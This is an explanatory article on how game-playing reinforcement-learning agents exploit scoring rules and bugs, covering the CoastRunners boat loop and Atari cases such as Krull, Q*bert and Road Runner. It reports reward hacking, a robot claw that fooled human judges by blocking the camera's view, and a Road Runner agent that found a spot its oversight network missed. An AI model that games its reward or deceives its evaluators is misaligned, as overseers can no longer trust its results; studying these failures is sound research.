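# How game-playing AI agents exploit scoring rules and software bugs

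## What does a game-playing agent maximise, and where can an unintended high score come from?

A game-playing agent is a computer program that learns to play a video game by trial and error. Researchers rarely give it the rules. They give it the picture on the screen, a set of buttons and a number to maximise, usually the game's own score. Higher scores mostly go with better play, as a human player would understand it, but occasionally the agent finds an exploit, a way to reach a high score that neither the game's designers nor the researchers intended. Researchers have documented exploits in boat-racing and car-racing games, and in games for the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977. Understanding these exploits requires some knowledge of what agents maximise and of the software that handles points before they reach the agent.

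### Reward and return

Most of these programs use reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) describes this as a class of methods for making decisions in sequence. The program that plays is the agent, and the game is its environment. At each step, the agent receives an observation, picks an action and gets back a single number, the reward. The agent's policy is the rule for choosing an action based on what it has observed. In the Atari work, the policy usually comes from a neural network, a function with very many adjustable values called weights. An episode is one run of the game from start to finish.

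Learning aims at a policy that makes the expected sum of rewards as large as possible. Many methods, however, count later rewards for less than earlier ones. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define the return from step t as

R(t) = r(t) + γ·r(t+1) + γ²·r(t+2) + … + γ^(T−t)·r(T)

where r is the reward at each step, T is the step at which the game ends and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.99, a point due 100 steps from now counts for about 0.37 of a point. A point due in 600 steps counts for 0.002.

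Researchers set the discount factor and the maximum episode length, and both can change which strategy is best. Suppose that, in an invented game, climbing to the top of a tower takes 600 steps, ends the episode and earns 1,000 points, while standing on a ledge near the bottom earns 10 points every 50 steps. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, the climb is worth about 2.4 points at the start and the ledge about 15. Without discounting, the better choice depends on the maximum episode length. The climb earns more if an episode can last 3,000 steps (1,000 points to 600), but the ledge earns more if it can last 6,000 (1,200 to 1,000).

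Researchers normally publish the undiscounted score, which is the plain total for the episode. In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) note the mismatch between this score and the discounted rewards used in training. They defend it on practical grounds, since agents that learn from discounted rewards generally get better undiscounted totals because discounting discourages them from putting off scoring.

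### Why the score became the reward

Researchers who build their own test problem also choose its reward, and they may unintentionally shape the test to suit their method. For this reason, Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2012), in *The Arcade Learning Environment*, wanted test problems from an independent party. Old video games fitted well because they were made for consumers rather than for machine learning research. The Atari 2600 has more than 500 original games, and most of them keep a running score. Researchers can use the change in score from one moment to the next as the reward, without having to define good play, and the same method works for dozens of games.

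Sutton and Barto write in the slides for their textbook, *Reinforcement Learning*, that a goal should specify what we want to achieve and not how. Arcade points do not quite specify either. Designers set them for people, who could be expected to have some idea of what the game was about and to get bored of repeating themselves, but an agent has only the points to guide it. Machado and colleagues call the score a natural measure of performance, but "not necessarily an indicator of AI progress", since an agent can raise it by collecting small rewards in a loop while ignoring what people would take to be the main goal.

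### The Arcade Learning Environment

Bellemare and colleagues built the Arcade Learning Environment (ALE), which became the standard way to train and test agents on Atari games. ALE uses Stella, an open-source emulator, a program that imitates the console's hardware. Stella runs the ROM, the original game program from the cartridge. These programs are typically two to four kilobytes, and the console had 128 bytes of working memory to hold everything that changes during play, including the score.

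The same game can exist as several ROMs. The release post *The Arcade Learning Environment: Version 0.7* (2021) gives the example of Breakout, which publishers issued with different colour encodings in different regions. The ALE now checks each ROM against a list of supported versions. This matters for studying exploits because a peculiarity of one version may not exist in another.

The agent has 18 actions: nine joystick positions (eight directions and the centre), each with or without the fire button. The console draws 60 frames a second, but under frame skipping the agent picks an action only every few frames and the ALE repeats it in between. The default is four frames, according to *Environments*, a documentation page from the Farama Foundation, which now maintains the ALE. That makes 15 decisions a second, so the 600 steps in the tower example would take 40 seconds of play. With a discount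 factor of 0.99, a reward that far off is worth very little to the agent.

Between the emulator and the agent is another layer, which Bellemare and colleagues call the game-handling layer. It works out each game's score and whether the game has ended. People write this code separately for each game, and the ROM's original developers were not involved.

An episode normally ends when the game does. In games where the player has several lives, some researchers instead end each training episode at the first lost life, hoping to teach the agent that dying is bad. Machado and colleagues recommend using only the end of the game, partly because the life count is game-specific information and partly because they doubt that using it helps. Under their rule, losing a life hurts the agent only by reducing the points it can earn afterwards.

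Two more features of the ALE affect what a score means. Researchers usually set an episode cap, a maximum game time, because a few games would otherwise never end; the first benchmark stopped play after five minutes. The emulated games are also deterministic, so the same button presses always lead to the same result unless the software adds randomness.

### Learning from steps and learning from totals

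Two families of training method turn up in the documented cases, and they respond to different things.

The historical example of reinforcement learning on Atari is DQN, the deep Q-network of Mnih and colleagues. Its network takes in the last four screens, shrunk and in grey, and puts out one number for each available action. That number is an estimate of the return that would follow if the agent took the action now and played as well as possible afterwards. Training compares the estimate with a target:

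target = reward just received + γ × (highest estimate for any action on the next screen)

A small change to the weights then narrows the gap. Over many repetitions, value spreads back from the screens where points arrive to the screens that lead there. When playing, the agent takes some actions at random to find new possibilities and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimate. Mnih and colleagues began with all actions random and reduced the random share to a tenth over the first million frames.

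This kind of method is sensitive to individual rewards and their timing. The agent finds nearby, frequent points early in its random play, and their value spreads quickly. It may never find a large reward that requires a long, exact sequence of moves, and then it has no value to pass back. The size of each reward also matters, unless researchers remove the differences. Mnih and colleagues did this with a form of reward clipping, setting every positive reward to 1 and every negative reward to −1 during training.

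An evolution strategy ignores the steps. Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, showed that this older idea could compete on Atari. They compared it with the published results of A3C, a reinforcement learning method from 2016, and it scored higher on 23 games and lower on 28. Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, then got comparable results from a simpler version that dates from the 1970s, the canonical evolution strategy. It has few parts:

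1. Start with a network whose weights form a long list of numbers θ, about 1.7 million of them in this case.
2. Make many copies (798 here) and add different random noise ε to the weights of each, scaled by a fixed step size σ.
3. Let every copy play one episode and note its score.
4. Sort the copies by score and keep the best μ of them; Chrabaszcz and colleagues mostly used 50.
5. Move θ by σ times a weighted average of the noise in those best copies, and begin again.

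The copy ranked i gets a weight in the average proportional to ln(μ + 0.5) − ln(i). With 50 survivors (μ = 50), the top copy gets about 8% of the total weight and the fiftieth about 0.02%. The weights depend only on rank, so a copy that finishes first by one point gets the same weight as one that finishes first by a million.

Such a method is therefore sensitive to the total at the end of an episode and to little else. It uses no discounting, so a policy that gives up points early and gains more later is ranked by its final total. The number of decisions per second hardly matters. Salimans and colleagues trained on Pong with frame skips of one, two, three and four, and learning was about equally fast each time. Episode length matters a great deal, as the tower example suggests, and so does the treatment of lives. Chrabaszcz and colleagues let each episode run through all the lives so that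 the network could learn strategies that span several of them.

The drawback is that the method has no information about which action earned the points. If none of the noisy copies does better than the rest, the ranking provides no useful information, and Chrabaszcz and colleagues saw runs keep the same mediocre policy for long stretches. But if a single copy happens to find a high-scoring exploit, it ranks first. Neither family of methods distinguishes points earned through an exploit from points earned in the intended way.

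### Four places where a score can go wrong

Sutton and Barto place the computation of reward outside the agent because the agent cannot change it arbitrarily. The agent can still act in the game in ways that make this computation produce a reward nobody intended. An emulator runs the game program, which adds points to a few bytes of memory according to its scoring rules. The interface reads those bytes, subtracts the previous reading and returns the difference as the reward, which the researchers' training code may then rescale or combine with other terms. An unintended high score can come from the scoring rules, a bug in the game program, a fault in the emulator or interface, or the researchers' changes to the reward.

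Scoring rules can lead to an unintended high score even when the software works as written. For example, a fishing game might award points for every catch and let the player throw the fish back and catch it again. An agent that keeps catching the same fish has found the best policy for that reward. Since there is no bug to fix, researchers can train on a different reward, report another measure alongside the score, or accept that the score measures something narrower than skill at the game.

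An unintended high score can also come from changes the researchers make to the reward, even when the game's own points are sound. Suppose they add a small bonus for each step towards an exit but deduct nothing for steps away from it. The agent can then collect the bonus repeatedly by pacing back and forth. The researchers, not the game's designers, are responsible for this kind of fault, and it is the easiest to fix because they can rewrite the reward themselves.

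A bug in a game program is behaviour that its programmers did not intend. In an invented treasure hunt, for example, a player who picks up the gold at the same instant as leaving the room finds the gold still there and can collect it for points again. Anyone with the original cartridge and quick enough hands could do the same. The publisher of a 1980s cartridge is unlikely to fix the bug, and a corrected ROM would no longer be the game on which everyone else had published results. Researchers are therefore mostly left to decide whether to count such a score and how to label it.

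A fault in the emulator or interface can give the agent points that never existed on the console. For example, the interface might read the wrong byte during a bonus round and report a running clock as a stream of points. According to *Game Integration*, the Farama Foundation's guide to a related toolkit for console games, whoever adds a game specifies the memory address of the score, the number of bytes it occupies and their order. One example puts the score at byte 128 and makes it four bytes long. A mistake in any of these details gives the agent wrong rewards even when the game itself runs correctly.

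The software layer between game and agent has had related errors. The Farama Foundation's *ALE Release Notes* list corrections to the way the ALE detected lives in Gravitar (2019) and to the end-of-game signal in Chopper Command (2022). The May 2026 version fixed an error affecting agents with continuous controls, whose attempts to move down and left had produced the wrong action. None of these entries mentions an inflated score, but such errors can be hard to spot from results alone. In the sample program in the Farama Foundation's *C++ Interface* guide, the printed "score" is just the sum of the rewards that the interface returned, so a misreading would go into the published figure unnoticed. The remedy is to correct the software and run the experiment again.

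Each case in the following sections has its main cause in one of these four places, and identifying which one takes evidence beyond the score. Researchers who altered the reward can calculate how many ordinary game points the same behaviour earns; if it earns few, the alteration is the cause. If a person repeats the moves on a real console and gets the same points, that rules out the emulator and the interface. Telling a bug from a badly chosen rule is harder because it depends on what the designers intended, and for a game of that age the best surviving evidence may be the printed manual.

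## Why did the CoastRunners boat circle instead of finishing the race?

CoastRunners is a browser-based boat-racing game. In 2016, researchers at OpenAI trained an agent to play it, and the agent learned to circle in one corner of the course instead of finishing the race. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described the result in a blog post, *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), which became one of the best-known accounts of an agent exploiting a scoring rule.

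Players of CoastRunners earn points by hitting targets along the route, and they earn none for progress through the race. Most people would still take the aim of the game to be finishing quickly, ahead of the other boats. OpenAI had assumed that a high score would go with finishing the race, so it included the game in an internal benchmark for reinforcement learning on racing games.

The agent found an isolated lagoon with three targets that reappear some time after a boat knocks them over. It turned in a large circle, timed so that it reached the targets just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way on the track, but it scored on average 20% higher than human players, and higher than a boat could by completing the course in the normal way.

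In a table of benchmark results, the agent would have looked very good at racing. Somebody discovered the behaviour by watching it play. In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, Clark (2025) credits Amodei with finding it and recalls the screen recording that went into the post.

### Why circling paid more

In *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world* (Wiblin, 2017), Amodei called the loop "the correct solution" because it was the way to get the most points. Nobody has shown that the loop is the best possible route, but it can outscore finishing the race if only targets earn points. Fire and collisions then only slow the agent down, while finishing stops it from earning more.

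This example uses invented numbers to compare racing with circling. Racing to the finish takes 1,000 steps, and the boat hits a 10-point target every 25 steps, so it ends the episode with 400 points. Circling the lagoon once takes 50 steps, and the agent gets 30 points at the end of each circle. For simplicity, the boat starts next to both the lagoon and the course.

If future points are not discounted, the circling boat passes the racing boat's final total on its fourteenth circle, at step 700. The racing boat cannot catch up because it can hit no more targets after it finishes. If the episode lasts 2,000 steps, circling earns 1,200 points.

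With a discount factor γ, a loop that pays r points every T steps and never stops is worth

r·γ^T + r·γ^(2T) + r·γ^(3T) + … = r·γ^T / (1 − γ^T)

at the start. A race that pays p points every s steps until it ends at step D is worth

p·γ^s·(1 − γ^D) / (1 − γ^s)

The table shows the results for the invented numbers and for a second version of the lagoon, where the targets take longer to return, so the boat can collect its 30 points only once every 100 steps.

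| | Racing to the finish | Circling every 50 steps | Circling every 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No discounting, episode of 2,000 steps | 400 | 1,200 | 600 |
| γ = 0.999, no episode limit | 250 | 585 | 285 |
| γ = 0.99, no episode limit | 35 | 46 | 17 |

With a discount factor (γ) of 0.99, the end of the race is so far off that it hardly affects the calculation, so the better choice is whichever scores faster. Circling earns 0.6 points a step, and racing earns 0.4. With γ at 0.999, the end of the race does matter, and circling's advantage grows because the boat can keep scoring after the race would have ended.

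A long enough respawn time, the delay before a target reappears, can make racing better than circling. Amodei told Wiblin that the targets also gave the boat a burst of speed, which would shorten each circle. But the boat gains nothing by returning before the targets reappear, so the respawn time sets a lower limit on T. If the invented targets take 100 steps to return, an agent with γ at 0.99 does better to race, while one with γ at 0.999 still does slightly better to circle. With no discounting and no limit on the episode, even a very long respawn time would not make racing better, since the points from circling eventually pass any fixed total.

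A bonus for finishing would be a weaker fix than one might expect, because the agent discounts distant rewards. With the discount factor γ at 0.99, a bonus point 1,000 steps away is worth about 0.00004 of a point. With the quick circle, the bonus would have to be about 250,000 points to make racing the better choice at the start. With γ at 0.999, about 910 points would be enough.

Without discounting, a much smaller bonus makes finishing worthwhile. In the 2,000-step episode, any bonus above 200 points is enough. The best plan is then to circle in the lagoon for the first 1,000 steps and race for the second 1,000, which earns 600 + 400 points plus the bonus, compared with 1,200 for circling throughout. The boat would finish the race, but a designer would not want it to spend half the episode circling first.

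The number of decisions per second also matters, because discounting applies per step, not per second. An agent that acts less often covers the same race in fewer steps, so it discounts the finish less.

### What OpenAI did not publish

None of these calculations can use the real figures, because the post gives no training algorithm, training time, discount factor, episode length, raw scores or code for the agent. It also omits how many people played for the human average and whether anyone had asked them to aim for points. People trying to win the race would have missed some points, so the comparison may be between players with different aims.

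The 20% margin is hard to interpret because the episode length is missing, and the boat earns more the longer it circles. In the invented example, the circling boat is 20% above the racer's final total at step 800 and 200% above it at step 2,000, though it plays no better. Unless the game itself limited the time, the published margin depends partly on when the researchers ended the episode.

OpenAI released the software platform used for the experiment. OpenAI's *Universe* (2016) describes a platform that let agents use a computer as a person does, by looking at the screen and sending key presses and mouse movements. The first release had 1,000 games written for Flash, a browser plug-in that has since been discontinued, and about 100 of them came with a reward. OpenAI reported success on several racing games after rescaling the rewards, but did not name the games. In the platform's code repository,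 OpenAI also referred users to a starter agent trained with the A3C algorithm, but no published source links that agent to the CoastRunners run.

Nobody appears to have published a reproduction of the experiment. OpenAI has deprecated Universe, and anyone repeating the experiment would first have to get an old Flash game running. Later accounts mostly rely on the original post. It is the only report listed under *Reinforcement Learning Reward Functions in Video Games* in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 accounts of surprising AI behaviour, also takes its version from that post.

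The exact margin therefore depends on OpenAI's own report, but there is little reason to doubt the behaviour, because similar loops have turned up elsewhere. OpenAI reported in *Gym Retro* (2018) that agents got stuck in point-earning loops in two console games, *Cheese Cat-Astrophe* and *Blades of Vengeance*. An even closer case comes from the strategy game StarCraft II, where agents could keep earning points from shields that regenerated, as the boat did from targets that reappeared. Mikayel Samvelyan told Dharna and colleagues that his team had rewarded agents for damaging enemy units, some of which had these shields. The agents let the shields recover and then damaged them again instead of destroying the units.

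### A working game and a poor proxy

The CoastRunners boat circled because of the game's scoring rules and OpenAI's decision to use the score as a proxy, or measurable stand-in, for winning. Neither author reports a bug. Amodei told Wiblin that the game was programmed to award points for hitting targets. He also described the race as a few laps long, which gives the targets an ordinary reason to reappear, since a boat would otherwise have none to hit on its second lap.

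A fault in the interface is a little harder to exclude. The Arcade Learning Environment reads scores from memory, but Flash games store theirs in too many different ways for that, so OpenAI used a neural network to read the digits on the screen. A misread digit could in principle have given the agent false points, but neither author mentions one, and hitting three targets over and over is enough to explain a high score.

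Dharna and colleagues attribute the circling partly to the layout of the course. The agent would probably not have circled forever if the targets had been in slightly different places or if there had been no lagoon, so they argue that one has to study the environment along with the reward. The invented example supports them, because doubling the respawn time was enough to make racing the better choice for one of the agents, although every target was still worth 10 points. This also makes OpenAI's original assumption seem less careless, since on a course without such a cluster of targets, a higher score could well have meant more progress in the race.

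### Three proposed remedies

Clark and Amodei first advised designing reward functions carefully. They then listed three lines of research that might help, but they don't report in the post that they tried any of them on CoastRunners.

One proposed remedy was learning from demonstrations, in which the agent imitates human play and needs no explicit reward. Since the vast majority of people would try to complete the course, the agent would too. This holds only if the agent is trained by imitation alone. OpenAI was already using human recordings in Universe. Imitation alone was enough for some browser tasks, but OpenAI also used it to give agents a sensible start before switching them to reinforcement learning on the given reward. An agent trained this way on CoastRunners would begin by racing, but could still learn to circle in the lagoon once it was trained on the score.

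Another approach was human feedback. People could judge the quality of whole episodes, or even share control with the agent, and OpenAI thought a very small amount of this might have prevented the circling. Amodei later worked on the idea with colleagues at OpenAI and at DeepMind, another AI laboratory. As he explained to Wiblin, the agent begins by acting at random and occasionally presents two video clips of its behaviour. A person picks the better one. A neural network then learns a reward function that would explain the person's choices, the agent trains to maximise that reward, and the person is shown new clips. In *Learning from human preferences*, Amodei, Christiano and Ray used the method to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, and found the result more elegant than a backflip trained on a reward they had written by hand.

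However, agents can also fool human judges. Dharna and colleagues retell a case from the same project, in which a robot claw was supposed to grasp an object. The judges saw the scene from a single angle, and the agent learned to place the claw between the camera and the object so that the claw only appeared to be holding it. The researchers responded by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

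The third proposal was transfer learning, which would involve training on many similar games and using them to infer a "common sense" reward for a new one. Because most racing games are about finishing, the inferred reward might favour finishing in CoastRunners, regardless of the game's own points system. OpenAI said all three approaches might have shortcomings, but described them only for this one. An agent might learn from many games that driving off the road carries a small penalty, and wrongly conclude that it matters little in a setting where the stakes are higher. If a neural network infers the reward, it may also be vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs that lead a network to a badly wrong output. Some situations could then get a high reward without matching any sensible goal.

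Amodei had hoped to use Universe to test such ideas by training agents on one Flash racing game and studying how they went wrong on another. But the games ran in real time, without pausing for the agent, which made learning much harder than the team had expected. Amodei told Wiblin that OpenAI was already moving away from the platform by July 2017.

A more direct fix is to reward the boat for distance covered along the track, as researchers often do in car racing. That requires knowing the boat's position on the course, but Universe gave users the screen and, for some games, the score, without access to the program's internal data.

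### How Clark and Amodei have used the case since

In the 2017 interview, Amodei used the boat to explain reward hacking, his term for what happens when a simple statement of a goal isn't quite right. He concluded that a small change in a reward can produce a large change in behaviour, and that a person can think they know what a reward function means and be wrong.

Clark discussed the boat again in October 2025, in a talk at a conference in Berkeley. By then he and Amodei had left OpenAI and helped to found Anthropic, another AI company. Clark recalled Amodei saying "I love this boat" when he found the behaviour, and adding, "It explains the safety problem". Clark then said the boat is no different from a language model trained on a reward that correlates with being helpful in conversation. In both cases, training maximises a stand-in for what people want, but the boat's result is easier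 to check because one can read the scoring rule and count the points. Clark calls the language model's reward function "confusing", and it is harder to tell which behaviour would score highest under it.

The details have changed in retelling. In Clark's talk, the boat hits a single high-score barrel in the middle of the course and bounces off walls, whereas the 2016 post describes three targets in a lagoon. Broadview Press' *Case Study* (2025), which accompanies a textbook on AI and human values, calls CoastRunners an Atari game, as do Dharna and colleagues. Universe included both Atari and Flash games, which may explain the mistake. The error could mislead anyone who wants to check the result, because there is no CoastRunners ROM to load into the Arcade Learning Environment.

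## Why do Atari agents repeat one part of a game or throw away lives?

Two years before the CoastRunners post, researchers at the University of Texas at Austin saw agents score in endless loops. In *A Neuroevolution Approach to General Atari Game Playing*, Hausknecht, Lehman and colleagues (2014) trained agents for 61 Atari games with neuroevolution, a family of methods that breeds neural networks over many generations. For each game they bred 150 generations of 100 networks. They judged each network only by its score in a single episode, which ended with the game or after 50,000 frames, a little under 14 minutes of play.

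In Gopher, Elevator Action and Krull, the agents found loops that could earn points indefinitely, and their scores were finite only because the number of frames was capped. The researchers thought this was unsurprising because the method optimises only the final score.

The Gopher agent's strategy hardly counts as an exploit, because the player is supposed to protect carrots from a gopher. The agent guarded its last carrot with quick reflexes and hard blows of the shovel, which a person would struggle to keep up for long. In Elevator Action, the agent repeated a timed series of jumps and ducks that dodged bullets and defeated enemies. According to the University of Texas at Austin's video page for the project, bullets sometimes touch the player and start the death animation, yet the player survives, possibly because of a bug in the game. If so, the agent's loop partly depends on that bug.

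### The extra life in Krull

The Krull loop comes from a rule that gives the player an extra life for surviving a stage called the Widow of the Web. The agent survived the stage, lost the extra life while crossing the Iron Desert on a Fire Mare, and ended up back at the web. Each round left it with more points and the same number of lives.

Hausknecht and colleagues thought this was probably a design flaw. They explain that most Atari games take the safer approach of giving extra lives at score thresholds that get further and further apart. As an invented example, suppose a player starts with three lives and repeats a loop, earning 4,000 points and then losing a life each round. If extra lives come at 10,000, 20,000 and 40,000 points, the player gains one in the third round and runs out of lives after the fourth, with 16,000 points. If every round instead brings an extra life, the player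 never runs out.

The loop runs over several screens, which helped the evolved agents beat two search programs at Krull. Those programs could try out moves in the emulator before choosing one, but the simpler one looked only about a third of a second ahead. Neuroevolution compares agents by their final scores, so it can favour a loop of any length that fits into an episode.

### Sitting still and hiding

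Some agents avoided most of the game without repeating a loop. In Kung Fu Master, the player is supposed to move through the map and defeat enemies, but the best agent sat still and hit whoever came to it. It scored 99,800 points, while the best human score on a website of Atari records was 65,130. The agent's score came from a single episode in an emulator with no randomness, so it might do worse if the game varied.

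In Beam Rider, a shooting game played along lanes, an agent learned to flick the joystick left and right so that its ship stayed between two lanes, where nothing could hit it. But it had to leave this safe spot to fire, and it scored less than the best human.

### Loops that keep a score low

Reinforcement learning agents also get stuck in loops, which often keeps their scores low. In *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019) trained Rainbow, which combines six improvements to DQN, and their own extended version of Rainbow. In some games the agent quickly found a loop that gave a small, steady reward and repeated it for the rest of its training. In Bank Heist, bonuses reappear when the player changes level, so the agent collected the same bonus repeatedly until time ran out and never reached a good score. The researchers saw very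 similar behaviour in Elevator Action, Kangaroo, Krull and Tutankham.

In Kangaroo, the agent learned to collect easy rewards on the first level and never tried to reach the next. Toromanoff and colleagues attribute this to poor exploration. Reward clipping may have made the problem worse, because a large reward for reaching the next level would have looked the same to the agent as a small one.

An agent can have trouble leaving a loop because it first has to make moves that it rates as worse. If a tenth of its actions are random, as in the original DQN, and it has 18 to choose from, its chance of randomly making one particular move is 1 in 180 at each step. Its chance of randomly making three particular moves in a row is about 1 in 5.8 million. Even if it makes those moves, it learns nothing useful unless a reward soon follows. Meanwhile, every trip around the loop confirms its estimate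 of the loop's value.

Time limits do little to stop agents from repeating one part of a game. Toromanoff and colleagues let episodes run for up to 100 hours but stopped any that went five minutes without a reward, and an agent that keeps earning rewards in a loop never triggers that rule. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) cites endless circling in Kangaroo as a reason to keep a shorter cap. A cap would end the episode, but the agent could circle again in the next one.

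Evolution strategies get stuck in a similar way. In most of Chrabaszcz and colleagues' runs on Seaquest, a submarine game, the agent dived to the bottom and fired left and right until it ran out of oxygen. This scores much better than random play, and a small random change to the network is unlikely to produce the more complicated behavior of surfacing for air in time. In Alien, an agent picked up an item that made it invincible, then went to where enemies appear and destroyed them as they arrived, but it couldn't tell when the invincibility ended.

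### When dying pays

In most Atari games, a lost life costs an agent only the points it could still have earned with it, so a policy that maximises the score will include dying whenever that brings in more. Chrabaszcz and colleagues found an example in Q*bert, where the player hops between platforms:

1. The agent collects some points at the start and then stops trying to complete the level.
2. It waits until an enemy that has been following it is right beside it.
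3. It jumps off the platforms, and the enemy jumps after it.
4. The agent loses a life, but the enemy's death earns enough points for an extra one.
5. The agent does the same thing again.

The agent can repeat this cycle only if it earns extra lives as fast as it loses them. If each extra life required many more points than the last, as in the safer games that Hausknecht and colleagues describe, the cycle would soon end. The agent could learn the cycle only because each training episode ran until it had no lives left. The cycle is separate from the Q*bert bug that Chrabaszcz and colleagues also found, which makes the platforms blink.

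In Road Runner, the player eats birdseed for points while running from the Coyote. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) describes a known exploit in which the agent dies on purpose at a precise moment so that it can repeat part of Level 1. It earns more there than it would on Level 2, because Level 2 takes a long time to master.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that replaying Level 1 earns 3,000 points per life, while on Level 2 a beginner earns 500 per life and an expert 8,000. Dying on purpose to return to Level 1 then earns more points for a beginner, but not for an expert. But an agent that keeps returning to Level 1 gets no practice on Level 2, so it stays a beginner there.

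Saunders and colleagues tried to stop the deaths on Level 1. One of them watched the agent play and blocked any move about to get it killed. They then trained a second network, the Blocker, to take over this job. An early version worked until about 16 million frames into training, when the death rate climbed. The agent had found it could run along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the Coyote. The Blocker had probably not learned to recognise the danger in that position.

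The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the Blocker's training examples and trained it again. Deaths fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame, compared with 0.005 for an agent with no oversight. But the score still rewarded dying, so the agent could gain points from any deaths the Blocker failed to prevent.

According to *First return, then explore* (2020), agents in Montezuma's Revenge also give up lives, in their case to get past hazards or return to a room's entrance more quickly.

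### Ending the episode at the first lost life

A simpler way to discourage deliberate deaths is to end each training episode when the agent loses a life. DQN's developers did this in 2015, although they tested the agent on whole games. The game continues after the death, but the training software records an ending there, so points scored later don't count towards the value of earlier moves.

For DQN, this means the learning target after a death includes only the reward just received, not the value of the next screen. Suppose that jumping off a platform earns 500 points at once and leads to a new life worth 2,000, while staying alive earns 1,500 and delays the next life so long that discounting makes its value negligible. With a discount factor of 0.99, jumping is worth 500 + 0.99 × 2,000 = 2,480 points, so the agent jumps. If the episode ends with the life, jumping is worth only 500, so the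 agent stays. In principle, the same change removes the reason to die in Road Runner, because the replay of Level 1 falls outside the episode.

It can also raise scores, and *Implementing the Deep Q-Network* (2017) calls it essential for matching DQN's published performance. The paper defends the extra information as reasonable because most first-time players already know that losing a life is bad, and it is hard to think of a case where it would be the best move. In Q*bert and Road Runner, however, losing a life may sometimes be the best move.

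The main argument against treating each life as a separate episode is that it gives the agent a false picture of the game. In Breakout, bricks cleared in one life stay cleared in the next, but an agent trained this way can't learn that its play in one life affects the next. *Observe and Look Further* (2018) explains that the agent also becomes too cautious, because it values everything after a death at zero. Extra caution wouldn't help the agent that sits still in Kung Fu Master, and it might encourage the one hiding in Beam Rider.

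The effect of ending training episodes at each lost life varies between games. *Dopamine* (2018), which describes a software framework for Atari research, shows gains in some of the simpler games, but the framework leaves the option off by default. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016) gives an example from Montezuma's Revenge, which it calls anecdotal. After 200 million frames, an agent with a bonus for exploring averaged 1,127 points when training episodes ran to the end of the game and 143 when they ended at each lost life. The best scores were 3,600 and 500, respectively.

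Machado and colleagues found in 2017 that researchers commonly trained agents both with and without information about lost lives. *Beyond The Rainbow* (2024) tested one agent both ways and concluded that the two kinds of result are not comparable.

### A wrong objective or poor exploration

When repeating one part of a game earns more points than playing it in full, the objective is wrong. Better training makes this worse, because a more capable agent will find the loop sooner and follow it more reliably. Fixing the objective requires a new reward or a different measure of success. If the loop earns less than full play, the score ranks the two correctly, but the agent hasn't explored well enough to find the better policy and needs a better way of searching.

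Telling them apart requires comparing the loop with good full play over the same length of time. In many Atari games, unlike in a boat race, a good player can also keep scoring for hours, so the comparison depends on which earns points faster. Few of the published accounts give enough information to work that out, so several of the verdicts in this table are tentative.

| Behaviour | Comparison | Likely problem |
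|---|---|---|
| Kung Fu Master: sitting still | 99,800 points, against 65,130 for the best human | Wrong objective |
| Krull: extra-life loop (2014) | Endless, but no figure for how fast it scores | Wrong objective if full play ends or scores more slowly |
| Beam Rider: hiding between lanes | Less than the best human | Poor exploration |
| Bank Heist: collecting the same bonus | Failed to reach a good score | Poor exploration |
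| Kangaroo: staying on the first level | Missed the rewards of later levels | Poor exploration |
| Seaquest: firing from the bottom | Dies quickly from lack of oxygen | Poor exploration |
| Alien: waiting where enemies appear | 4,581 to 5,879 in three runs, against 4,746 for a strong agent from 2017 | Unclear |
| Q*bert: trading lives for points | Probably 16,673 or less, against 21,793 for the same 2017 agent | Probably poor exploration |
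| Road Runner: dying to replay Level 1 | More than one human player, probably less than mastering Level 2 | Depends on the comparison |

The Q*bert entry is partly a guess, because Chrabaszcz and colleagues do not say which of their runs produced the life-for-points cycle. One of their three main runs found the blinking-platform bug. The other two averaged 16,673 and 5,137 points, so the cycle probably averaged no more than 16,673.

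The 2017 agent comes from *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations*, in which researchers trained agents first on recordings of human play and then by reinforcement learning. The paper says that agents typically reach superhuman scores in Road Runner through an exploit quite unlike human play. Saunders and colleagues call the exploit a local optimum, a policy that beats its close variants but is not the best one available. These descriptions are compatible, because the exploit can beat the best human recording, which scored 20,200 points, and still score less than a player who has mastered Level 2.

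The recordings are also relevant to OpenAI's suggestion that demonstrations might have prevented the circling in CoastRunners. In Road Runner, the agent that started from recordings of human play learned faster than a similar agent without them for the first 36 million steps, after which the two scored about the same. The paper doesn't report whether the agent with recordings also took up the exploit.

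Researchers have also disagreed about Kangaroo, Krull and Tutankham. A rough classification in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* puts all three among the "score exploit" games, where an agent can maximise the score through simple random exploration without achieving the game's stated goal. Toromanoff and colleagues call the loops in these games sub-optimal, and they have the stronger case. They compared their agents with human world records and found that, in half of the games they tested, their best agent got no more than about 3% of the way from random play to the record. Elevator Action is harder to classify because it had no registered record.

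Another test is to improve an agent's exploration and see whether its score goes up. The same 2016 paper reports results for the A3C algorithm with and without a bonus for reaching unfamiliar screens. The bonus raised the average score in Kangaroo from 47 to 5,476, but in Krull only from 7,263 to 7,588, and in Kung Fu Master it barely changed the score. A large gain shows that the agent had been missing a better policy, but a small gain is harder to interpret, because the agent may already have been close to the best policy or the bonus may have been too weak to get it out of a loop.

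### Healing and pacing in Pokémon Red

Agents recently trained on Pokémon Red, a 1996 role-playing game for the Game Boy, have shown the same kinds of behaviour. The game takes many hours to finish and has no running score, so researchers write the reward themselves. Dharna and colleagues describe an agent that Peter Whidden trained, rewarding it for seeing new things. The agent fixated on animated scenery, which kept earning this reward, until Whidden raised the threshold for what counted as new.

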